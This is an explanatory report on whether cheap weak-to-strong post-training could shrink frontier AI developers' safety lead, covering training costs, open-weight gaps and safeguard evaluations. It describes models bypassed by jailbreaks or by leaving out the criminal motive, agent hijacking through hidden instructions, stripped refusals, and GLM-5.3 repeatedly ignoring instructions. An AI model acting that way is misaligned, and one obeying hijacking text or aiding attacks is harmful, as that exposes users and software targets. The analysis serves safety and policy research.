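# Does Cheap Post-Training by Weak Supervisors Erode the Safety Lead of Frontier AI Developers?

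## The argument, and the training steps it depends on

Post-training is what developers do to a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) after it has learned from a very large body of text and before they release it. It turns a program that only continues text into one that follows instructions, reasons through problems and refuses some requests. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), researchers let a small model supervise part of this work on a much larger one, and the larger model ended up performing much better than its supervisor. They did this as early safety research, with the small model standing in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But if the technique makes good post-training possible without a large laboratory, more groups can turn a raw model into a highly capable one, with or without safety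 training. The frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, would then lose some of the lead that lets them deal with dangers before anyone else meets them.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) describes an example. The team raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters that anyone can download, from 48.3% to 58.3% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. This took about four hours on eight A100s, a common data-center processor. An earlier project, Polaris, had reached a comparable score with the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning, using 32 A100s for at least a week. The new method needed less computing because it used a helper model of 1.5 billion parameters that had already gone through its own reinforcement learning.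 The team measured how that training had changed the helper's choice of words, and pushed Qwen3-1.7B's choices in the same direction.

Such comparisons usually use the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processing unit (the chip that does most AI training) running for one hour. Eight chips running for four hours use 32 GPU-hours, and 32 chips running for a week use 5,376. At $1.50 an hour, the A100 rental price in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), the first costs $48 and the second roughly $8,000. The $48 excludes the helper's own training, and the helper, at 51.3%, was at first slightly better than the model it improved. But the same helper also raised a 7-billion-parameter model, which was ahead of it from the beginning, from 56.7% to 63.1%. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the worry is about what follows if the method works on large ones.

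### How a language model is made

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training means adjusting the weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for a leading model. The result is called a base model. Its weights encode a lot of information about the world, but it is awkward to use. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

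Most companies don't publish the details of what comes next. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, does, and its Olmo 3 models are among the best-documented examples. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the institute trained the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and instructions, then another 100 billion that included many long documents. Post-training followed in three steps.

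In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses, using the same next-token procedure as before. This can take very little compute. In *PriFT* (2026), fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics took two hours on four GPUs, or 8 GPU-hours.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, shifting probability from the worse response to the better one. Olmo 3 uses a version called direct preference optimization (DPO). An older, related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model based on people's judgments of its answers.

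The last step is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works wherever a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or coding. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Nobody has to write example solutions, but the model has to generate its attempts token by token throughout training, and this is the main expense. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that this step took 1,697 GPU-hours for two Cantonese-language models, not counting failed training runs, against 327 for all their other training combined. On the smaller model, writing the attempts took about four-fifths of the time. *Glasseek* (2026), a recipe for training a 9-billion-parameter model to search the web, used 240 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 1,536 for reinforcement learning. The cheap recipes this report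 examines aim to replace this stage, or to run it on a small model instead of a large one.

Olmo 3 took about 47 days to train up to the base model and about nine more to post-train, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s (the successor to the A100). At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $2.75 million. Part of the nine days was spent running the same stage several times with different settings because, as Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge, post-training theory is not developed enough to predict the right ones. The $2.75 million excludes the cost of generating training data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an account of the project's energy use, reports that generating synthetic examples for the Olmo 3 family took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a government supercomputer, compared with about 1.4 million for the training run itself. The chips differ, so the two numbers are not exactly comparable, but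 generating the data was still a large expense, which anyone who now downloads it for free avoids.

That caution about chips applies to GPU-hours in general. *Search From the Start* (2026), for instance, has separate totals for two generations of Nvidia hardware, since an hour on the newer one buys more computing. Regulators have mostly preferred a unit that does not depend on the chip: the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic. A standard rule of thumb puts the total for training at

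FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For the main pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3, this gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. An A100 performs at most 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the 32 GPU-hours that Feng and colleagues used amount to less than 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one 30,000th of the Olmo figure. The two models differ greatly in size, so the ratio is not a precise comparison, but it gives a rough idea of how little a short post-training run adds to this kind of count.

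### Where safety training comes in

Developers mix safety examples into the data for fine-tuning and preference tuning rather than running safety training as a separate stage. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, the data include harmful requests with refusals and similarly worded harmless requests with helpful answers. Without the harmless requests, nearly every short request in the safety data would lead to a refusal, and the model could easily end up refusing short requests of any kind.

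Whoever does the post-training therefore determines what the model will refuse, sometimes unintentionally. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) searched Dolci, the public dataset used for Olmo 3, and found several examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. It also found that the models were less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) after preference tuning than before. Reinforcement learning on mathematics gives a model no reward for refusing a request for a weapon and no penalty for granting one, because the program that assigns the rewards only checks answers to equations.

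Refusals are also only one layer of protection. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. A key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one matters less. The safeguards outside the model stay on the company's servers, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

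### Two directions of teaching

Public debate tends to confuse two ways of using one model to train another. They work in opposite directions and have quite different requirements.

In distillation, a strong teacher trains a weaker student. The teacher answers a large number of prompts, and the student learns to reproduce the answers or, in some versions, the teacher's probabilities for each token. Surprisingly few examples can be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions work in which 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one. Distillation can help others catch up, but it cannot push the frontier forward by itself, because the student needs a better model to learn from.

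In weak-to-strong training, a weak supervisor trains a stronger student. The supervisor may provide labels, as in OpenAI's original experiments, where a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. It may provide worked solutions, as in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models on solutions written by models a fraction of their size. Or it may provide a direction of change, as the helper of Feng and colleagues did. The success of this training seems odd because, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes, training pushes the student to fit the weak model's labels, errors included, and yet the student does more than imitate. OpenAI's explanation was that a strong model has already acquired the relevant abilities in pretraining, and the supervisor only has to elicit them.

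In practice, distillation and weak-to-strong training differ in the access they require. To distill, a group needs the strong teacher's outputs but not its weights, so a paid account may be enough. The teacher's owner can respond by closing accounts or showing less of the model's reasoning. For weak-to-strong training, a group normally needs the strong student's weights, because training changes them. An account with the student's owner is enough only if the owner sells fine-tuning as a service, and the owner then keeps control of the training.

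Open-weight models are therefore important, because anyone can download their parameters, run them and train them further. (Fully open-source releases such as Olmo 3 also include the training data and code, which many open-weight releases omit.) A developer cannot recall the weights once it has released them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the safeguards of such models are easier to remove, and that people can run the models where nobody is monitoring. So a company can interfere with distillation for as long as it operates its model, but its control over weak-to-strong training largely ends when it releases the weights.

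The term "distillation" doesn't reliably indicate whether the stronger model is the one being trained. Feng and colleagues use it for their weak-to-strong method, and so does *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026). It is safer to check which model is stronger and which model's weights change.

Some work does not fit neatly on either side. In *Allspark* (2026), a small trained model and a strong model take turns writing a chain of reasoning. The strong model's weights do not change, but the user must be able to write into its reasoning. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) combines a strong teacher with a weak one that serves as a contrast. The two directions can also follow one another. The 7-billion-parameter student of Feng and colleagues had already been distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 before any weak helper was involved.

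### The five premises

With these distinctions in place, the worry becomes an argument:

1. Weak supervisors can bring a strong base model close to the best quality that it could achieve.
2. Doing this is cheap.
3. Suitable base models are available outside the frontier companies.
4. Safety training does not carry over by itself.
5. Rules triggered by training compute do not catch the result.

Therefore the safety lead of frontier developers shrinks.

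"Best quality" in premise 1 means the best for that base model. Yuan and colleagues compare weak supervision with full reinforcement learning on the same student, and report that it recovers close to 94% of the gain. *Trust Functions* (2026), which discards the weak supervisor's less reliable labels, uses training on correct answers as its benchmark, and its students score very close to or even above it. Neither benchmark is the performance of a frontier model. A mediocre base model is still mediocre at its best, so the argument needs premise 3.

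The cost of post-training can mean the cost of the last training run alone, or it can include everything that had to exist before it, such as the helper, the data and the failed attempts. Those who make the argument usually mean the last run, where the savings look large; Yuan and colleagues report a 25-fold cut in training time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open weights, predicts that developers will keep releasing increasingly capable open-weight models, partly for reasons of national strategy.

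Premise 4 covers three possibilities. A group that starts from a base model may never add safety training. A group that starts from a finished model, as Feng and colleagues did, may erode its refusals. And a weak supervisor may pass on skill in mathematics but no restraint about its use. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Premise 5 depends on the arithmetic given earlier. Nearly all of a model's training FLOP comes from pretraining. If a law identifies powerful models by their total training FLOP, a group that adds one part in thousands to somebody else's model may never use enough compute itself to come near the threshold.

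The conclusion is about a safety lead, meaning the part of the frontier developers' advantage that bears on safety, whether that is time ahead of others, better safeguards, or better knowledge of how to make models behave as intended. The first three premises, if true, establish only that capability spreads. The models that spread would still refuse harmful requests if safety training carried over, and a regulator would at least know whom to ask about them if the rules covered them.

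## What a safety lead is, and how large it is now

A safety lead can consist of better safeguards, better knowledge of alignment (how to make a model do what its developers intend and check that it does), or time that a developer could spend on caution. A developer can have one of these without the others, though people often speak of "the lead" as if they rose and fell together.

A developer can be cautious without having a time lead. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at hacking as the best American models. Although Z.ai was behind, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

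Safeguards can lag much further than capability. The nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was only months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

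Knowledge of alignment may be scarce even among frontier developers. Anthropic has elaborate safeguards and some of the world's most capable models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's risk report in October 2026 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one.

### The time lead

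A common way to measure a time lead is to take an open-weight model's score, find the earliest closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that scored as well, and count the months between the two releases. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka estimated the gap using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

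The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the release-date method on the same firm's index to track the gap over time. The gap was widest for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and narrowest for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, at 2.2 months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a longer gap in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and that the best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier.

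This estimate differs from Raschka's three months partly because it covers a different subject. On Epoch AI's general index, which combines benchmarks from many fields, the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. That is 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Because this result is close to Raschka's, the choice of tasks probably matters more here than who measured the gap.

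The estimates also concern different models. Epoch published its cyber figure a week before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index at its launch, so a comparison made after that would give a shorter gap. But Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that use a security flaw to attack software), according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). That would lengthen the gap in hacking and leave the general gap much the same.

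Even after that reduction, the model performed about as well on three simulated computer networks as Claude Mythos 5, which represents the closed frontier of June 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran the comparison and reported it in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot announced its model in October and released the weights in November, so the gap was four or five months. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

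An open-weight model can be less far behind at hacking than it is overall. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), found that the model's overall capabilities resemble those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while its hacking resembles that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI combines results from many tasks on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance at a task would succeed about ten times in eleven if it had 400 more points.

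Estimates like these depend heavily on which benchmarks go into them. CAISI published the separate scores, a few of which appear here in percent.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public) | Solve hard high-school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (public) | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
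| ExploitBench (public) | Build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 appears to have caught up on mathematics and science tests, but models now score so high on them that little room remains for a difference. Developers can also train for a public test, sometimes accidentally because its questions circulate on the web. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The difference can be large for a single model. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the record gap of 2.2 months on Artificial Analysis's index, but CAISI put it about eight months behind. It also did worse on CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's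 technical report suggests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

Raschka's three-month figure is therefore near the short end of a range that extends to eight months or more. It also leaves out models that companies have not yet made public, such as Mythos Preview, which had the highest exploit score in the table and which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

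Moonshot's two latest models provide partial evidence of how much of this gap post-training can close. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. On a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

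Three months later, K3.1 Pro roughly matched the best closed models from June. Maier notes that it uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. The improvement can't be measured exactly because the institutes used different tests in July and December, but post-training apparently accounted for most of it. That post-training was expensive, however. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro received substantially more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, across hundreds of kinds of task. If using a weak supervisor could avoid most of that expense, the time lead would be much easier to erode.

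### Safeguards

CAISI's newest evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model is its September 2026 assessment of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 also covers biology and the security of AI agents, and explains in detail how CAISI tests safeguards.

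CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests for help with hacking, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and when it did respond, the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, with up to 300 turns each, and it never refused. An attacker can therefore get the model's full help by leaving out the criminal motive. This is consistent with SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it.

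GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so these results measure only how readily the models answered.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, the model appeared to resist them for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as American closed models. Resistance to hijacking protects the agent's user from outsiders but doesn't prevent a user from using the agent to cause harm.

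The comparison with American models is somewhat uneven. CAISI tested those models with the filters that the public encounters, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai's service may have. The results may therefore make Z.ai's service look less safe than it is. CAISI also left the model's refusals in place, and anyone with the weights can remove them, so the results are too optimistic about the downloaded model. CAISI describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

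Later models have not clearly improved on this. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past these safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was comparing its own product, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are consistent with its findings.

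The frontier developers' advantage in safeguards is therefore large. It need not shrink as their time lead does, because a downloaded copy of a model lacks the company's screening and monitoring, however capable the model is. By contrast, Moonshot weakened its model's ability to write exploits, and that limit carries over to every copy, at least until someone trains the ability back in.

### Knowledge of alignment

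Nobody knows how to express a lead in alignment knowledge in months. The best available evidence is about how much the leaders know, and METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is not very encouraging. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this is true, but it attributed little of the low risk to safeguards or alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

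If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, that reason will no longer hold once it can. Anthropic would then need the knowledge about alignment for which METR could not find good evidence. So would any developer that matches Anthropic's model a few months later, probably with less monitoring. Anthropic may well know more about alignment than those developers do, but it could still know too little.

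There is little evidence about the followers. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in its tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That is a bad sign in a model that also completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. But METR's doubts about Anthropic concern a different question, so we can't measure a gap by comparing the two findings.

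Alignment knowledge also differs from the other advantages because a developer can share it with little loss to safety. If Anthropic published a reliable way to align models, its rivals' models would become safer too, and the world would be better off even though Anthropic had lost that part of its lead.

### What a lead is worth

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example of a developer trying to use its lead to improve safety. In spring 2026, the company judged that the model could build sophisticated exploits on its own and that other models would soon be able to do the same. It gave the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who concluded about five months after the announcement that comparable models, including GLM-5.3,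 had arrived. According to UK AISI, the gap also gives governments and companies that build no models advance notice of what will soon be available without protections.

Defenders need that notice because a head start does little good if it ends before users have installed the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a test in which Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

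A leader can also use its position to shape norms. Anthropic has published a framework for judging jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model, invited criticism from academia, industry and government, and said it hopes to establish a common standard. Rivals are more likely to adopt such a standard while the company proposing it sells a model they want to match, though they can still ignore it. Z.ai was less strict than the American companies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week evaluation with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable models for exploits.

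Critics reply that competition erodes the lead before anyone can use it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that open-weight models have made it pointless to debate who should have access to Mythos. He interprets a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can now limit abilities like those of Mythos to people with good intentions.

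Frontier developers also face pressure from each other. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had just made its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and that it outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. This competition seems to be the most serious problem for the idea of using a lead to slow down. The gap of three to eight months is between open-weight models and the best closed model, whoever made it. A single company may be only weeks ahead of its nearest closed rival, and if it pauses for three months, the rival will overtake it. Frontier developers could use the larger gap only by slowing down together.

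Some observers still think the gap will last. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. They may be right, but a lead that lasts only because the developer keeps racing is of limited use for caution, since each month the developer waits shortens the lead by a month.

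A different objection is that a lead concentrates power. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that advanced cyber-defense tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a limited number of closed-model companies. Z.ai has an obvious commercial interest in this view, but it has a point. The developer of Mythos Preview chose which defenders would get the head start, and anyone it left out had to wait for a model like GLM-5.3. How much they lost by waiting is less clear, because Axios notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models.

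Open-weight models also help safety research, a benefit that even UK AISI recognizes despite its worries about their misuse. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai had published the weights, and outside researchers need a model's weights to change its training and observe the results. This is a good argument for open-weight models, but a weaker one for having them at the frontier. Feng and colleagues did their weak-to-strong experiments on models with a few billion parameters. Dangers that appear only in highly capable models are harder to study on such small models, so a narrower time lead would help outside researchers study them, but it would also help attackers.

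## What a weak supervisor can teach a stronger model

The research behind premise 1 began in 2023 with Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on a task with correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and treated its score as the best the large model could do.

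They reported the results as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero.

The student usually did better than that, by an amount that depended on the task. On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. About a fifth of the gap remained,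 and OpenAI described the resulting model as typically between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is about a generation behind GPT-4.

On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the performance gap.

The worst results were for reward modeling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. This is a serious exception to premise 1, because reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on such predictions. A group with only a weak supervisor might get a model that solves problems well long before it gets one that judges well what people want. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend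 using them in practice.

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open-weight models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The PGR was positive on 21 of the 25 datasets, and all the models were nearly perfect on the other four. The group also tried changing the training objective, relabeling the data and discarding suspicious labels, but none of these consistently beat plain training. OpenAI's confidence term did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which could easily be chance (p = 0.135). EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. It also noted that a developer needs some reliable answers to check whether the training worked.

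### What counts as a gain

PGR credits the training with everything above the supervisor's score, including what the student could already do. This can be very misleading. In one of the experiments in *Trust Functions*, a 1-billion-parameter model that answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly supervised a 13-billion-parameter model that answered 73.8%. After training on the weak labels the larger model reached 74.7%, and correct labels would have brought it to 81.2%. The PGR is

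(74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1) = 83%.

But the training added only 0.9 of the 7.4 points available, or 12%, the figure *Trust Functions* gives. This is the relevant figure for the safety lead, because anyone who has downloaded the larger model already has its 73.8%, and the supervisor contributes only the gain above that.

### Learning from worked solutions

Yuan and colleagues gave the student the supervisor's reasoning rather than only a label with the answer. The supervisors were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the students were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Each supervisor wrote one solution to each problem in a harder subset of MATH, a collection of high-school competition mathematics. The student then learned to reproduce the solutions through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The team compared training on all of the solutions, only those with the correct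 final answer, and only those with a wrong one.

Their 94% comes from the 7-billion-parameter student and the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, with only the correct solutions. On 500 test problems, the teacher scored 59.0%. The student scored 60.2% before training and 79.0% afterwards, and reinforcement learning on the same student gave 80.2%. Yuan and colleagues use the PGR formula with reinforcement learning as the ceiling:

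(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 20.0 / 21.2 = 94%.

The choice of starting point makes no difference here because teacher and student started with nearly the same score. Measured from the student's own earlier score, the gain is 18.8 of 20.0 points, again 94%. The remaining 1.2 points are six problems out of 500, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For this pair of models, on this test, the cheap method did about as well as reinforcement learning.

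Other pairs did less well. These are the scores on the same test, in percent, with parameters in billions (B):

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student before | After all solutions | After correct solutions only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| 7B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| 14B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
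| 14B | 7B | 77.8 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 80.6 |

Training on the smallest teacher's unfiltered solutions lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. The formula still gives a recovery of 41% because it measures the gain over the teacher's 32.2%.

The 14-billion-parameter student did slightly better when it learned from the 7-billion-parameter teacher than when it was trained with reinforcement learning. But that teacher, though smaller, scored 77.8% to the student's 62.2%, so this is closer to ordinary distillation. The same is true of the 32-billion-parameter student's best results, which came from a teacher that scored 80.6% when the student scored 60.4%. The larger students recovered less with the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, which really was weaker. Averaged over five benchmarks, and using only correct solutions, the 14-billion-parameter student recovered 71% and the 32-billion-parameter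 student 69%. Two students are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect 94% from a student hundreds of times larger than its teacher.

In a few cases, the student beat reinforcement learning even with a weak teacher. In the clearest case, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 62.5% on the AMC, another mathematics competition, compared with 57.5% for reinforcement learning. The test has only 40 problems, so the difference is two problems, and the team sampled only one answer per problem.

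### What the 25-fold saving includes

Yuan and colleagues got their best results by using the true answers to discard wrong solutions, so the weak model was not the only source of supervision. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also needs true answers, so the recipe is no more demanding than the method it replaces. Without the filter, the 7-billion-parameter student gained 11 points instead of 18.8, a little over half the gain from reinforcement learning.

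The teachers had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues took them ready-made from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of such models. The 25-fold saving compares training times for the 7-billion-parameter student and excludes the time spent training the teacher. If training time for reinforcement learning is roughly proportional to model size, training a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher takes about 21% as long as training the student directly. Fine-tuning the student adds another 4%, so a group that had to train its own teacher would cut total training time by a factor of about four. A group that can download a teacher, or reuse an old one on a new student, saves the full factor of 25.

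The teacher's reinforcement learning seems to be essential. Yuan and colleagues also tried teachers that had not had any, and making these larger, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, did not noticeably improve the student. With all solutions included, the largest of them brought the 7-billion-parameter student to 67.2%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with reinforcement learning brought it to 71.2%. So the expensive stage doesn't disappear. Somebody still has to run it, but can run it on a small model. (Feng and colleagues also rely on a small model's reinforcement learning, but they transfer the change in its probabilities instead of its solutions.)

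The need for correct answers may be easier to avoid. *Trust Functions* trains a small network to predict whether a weak teacher's answer is correct, using the teacher's internal activations at the end of the answer. The network learns this on a dataset with known answers, then selects the teacher's most trustworthy answers on another dataset without known answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model that had gained only 0.9 points from weak labels, training on the selected answers raised the score to 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for correct labels.

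In mathematics, a teacher that solved only 4.3% of the test problems supervised an 8-billion-parameter student that solved 18.9%. The student's score rose to 26.6% with filtered answers and 27.4% with correct ones. It also rose to 26.0% with a random selection of the teacher's answers, so most of the gain did not depend on the filter. The network did much worse when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so a developer still needs known answers from a similar task.

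### Why flawed solutions can help

A student can improve even by imitating its teacher's failures. These are average scores over the five benchmarks, in percent:

| Student and teacher | Before | Wrong solutions only | All solutions | Correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, taught by 1.5B | 30.7 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| 14B, taught by 7B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| 32B, taught by 14B | 38.9 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |

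In Yuan and colleagues' table, the 7-billion-parameter student did better with all the solutions than with wrong ones only, though they write the opposite. Only the 14-billion-parameter student did better with wrong solutions alone, by 0.3 points. Still, wrong solutions alone produced well over half of the improvement in every row.

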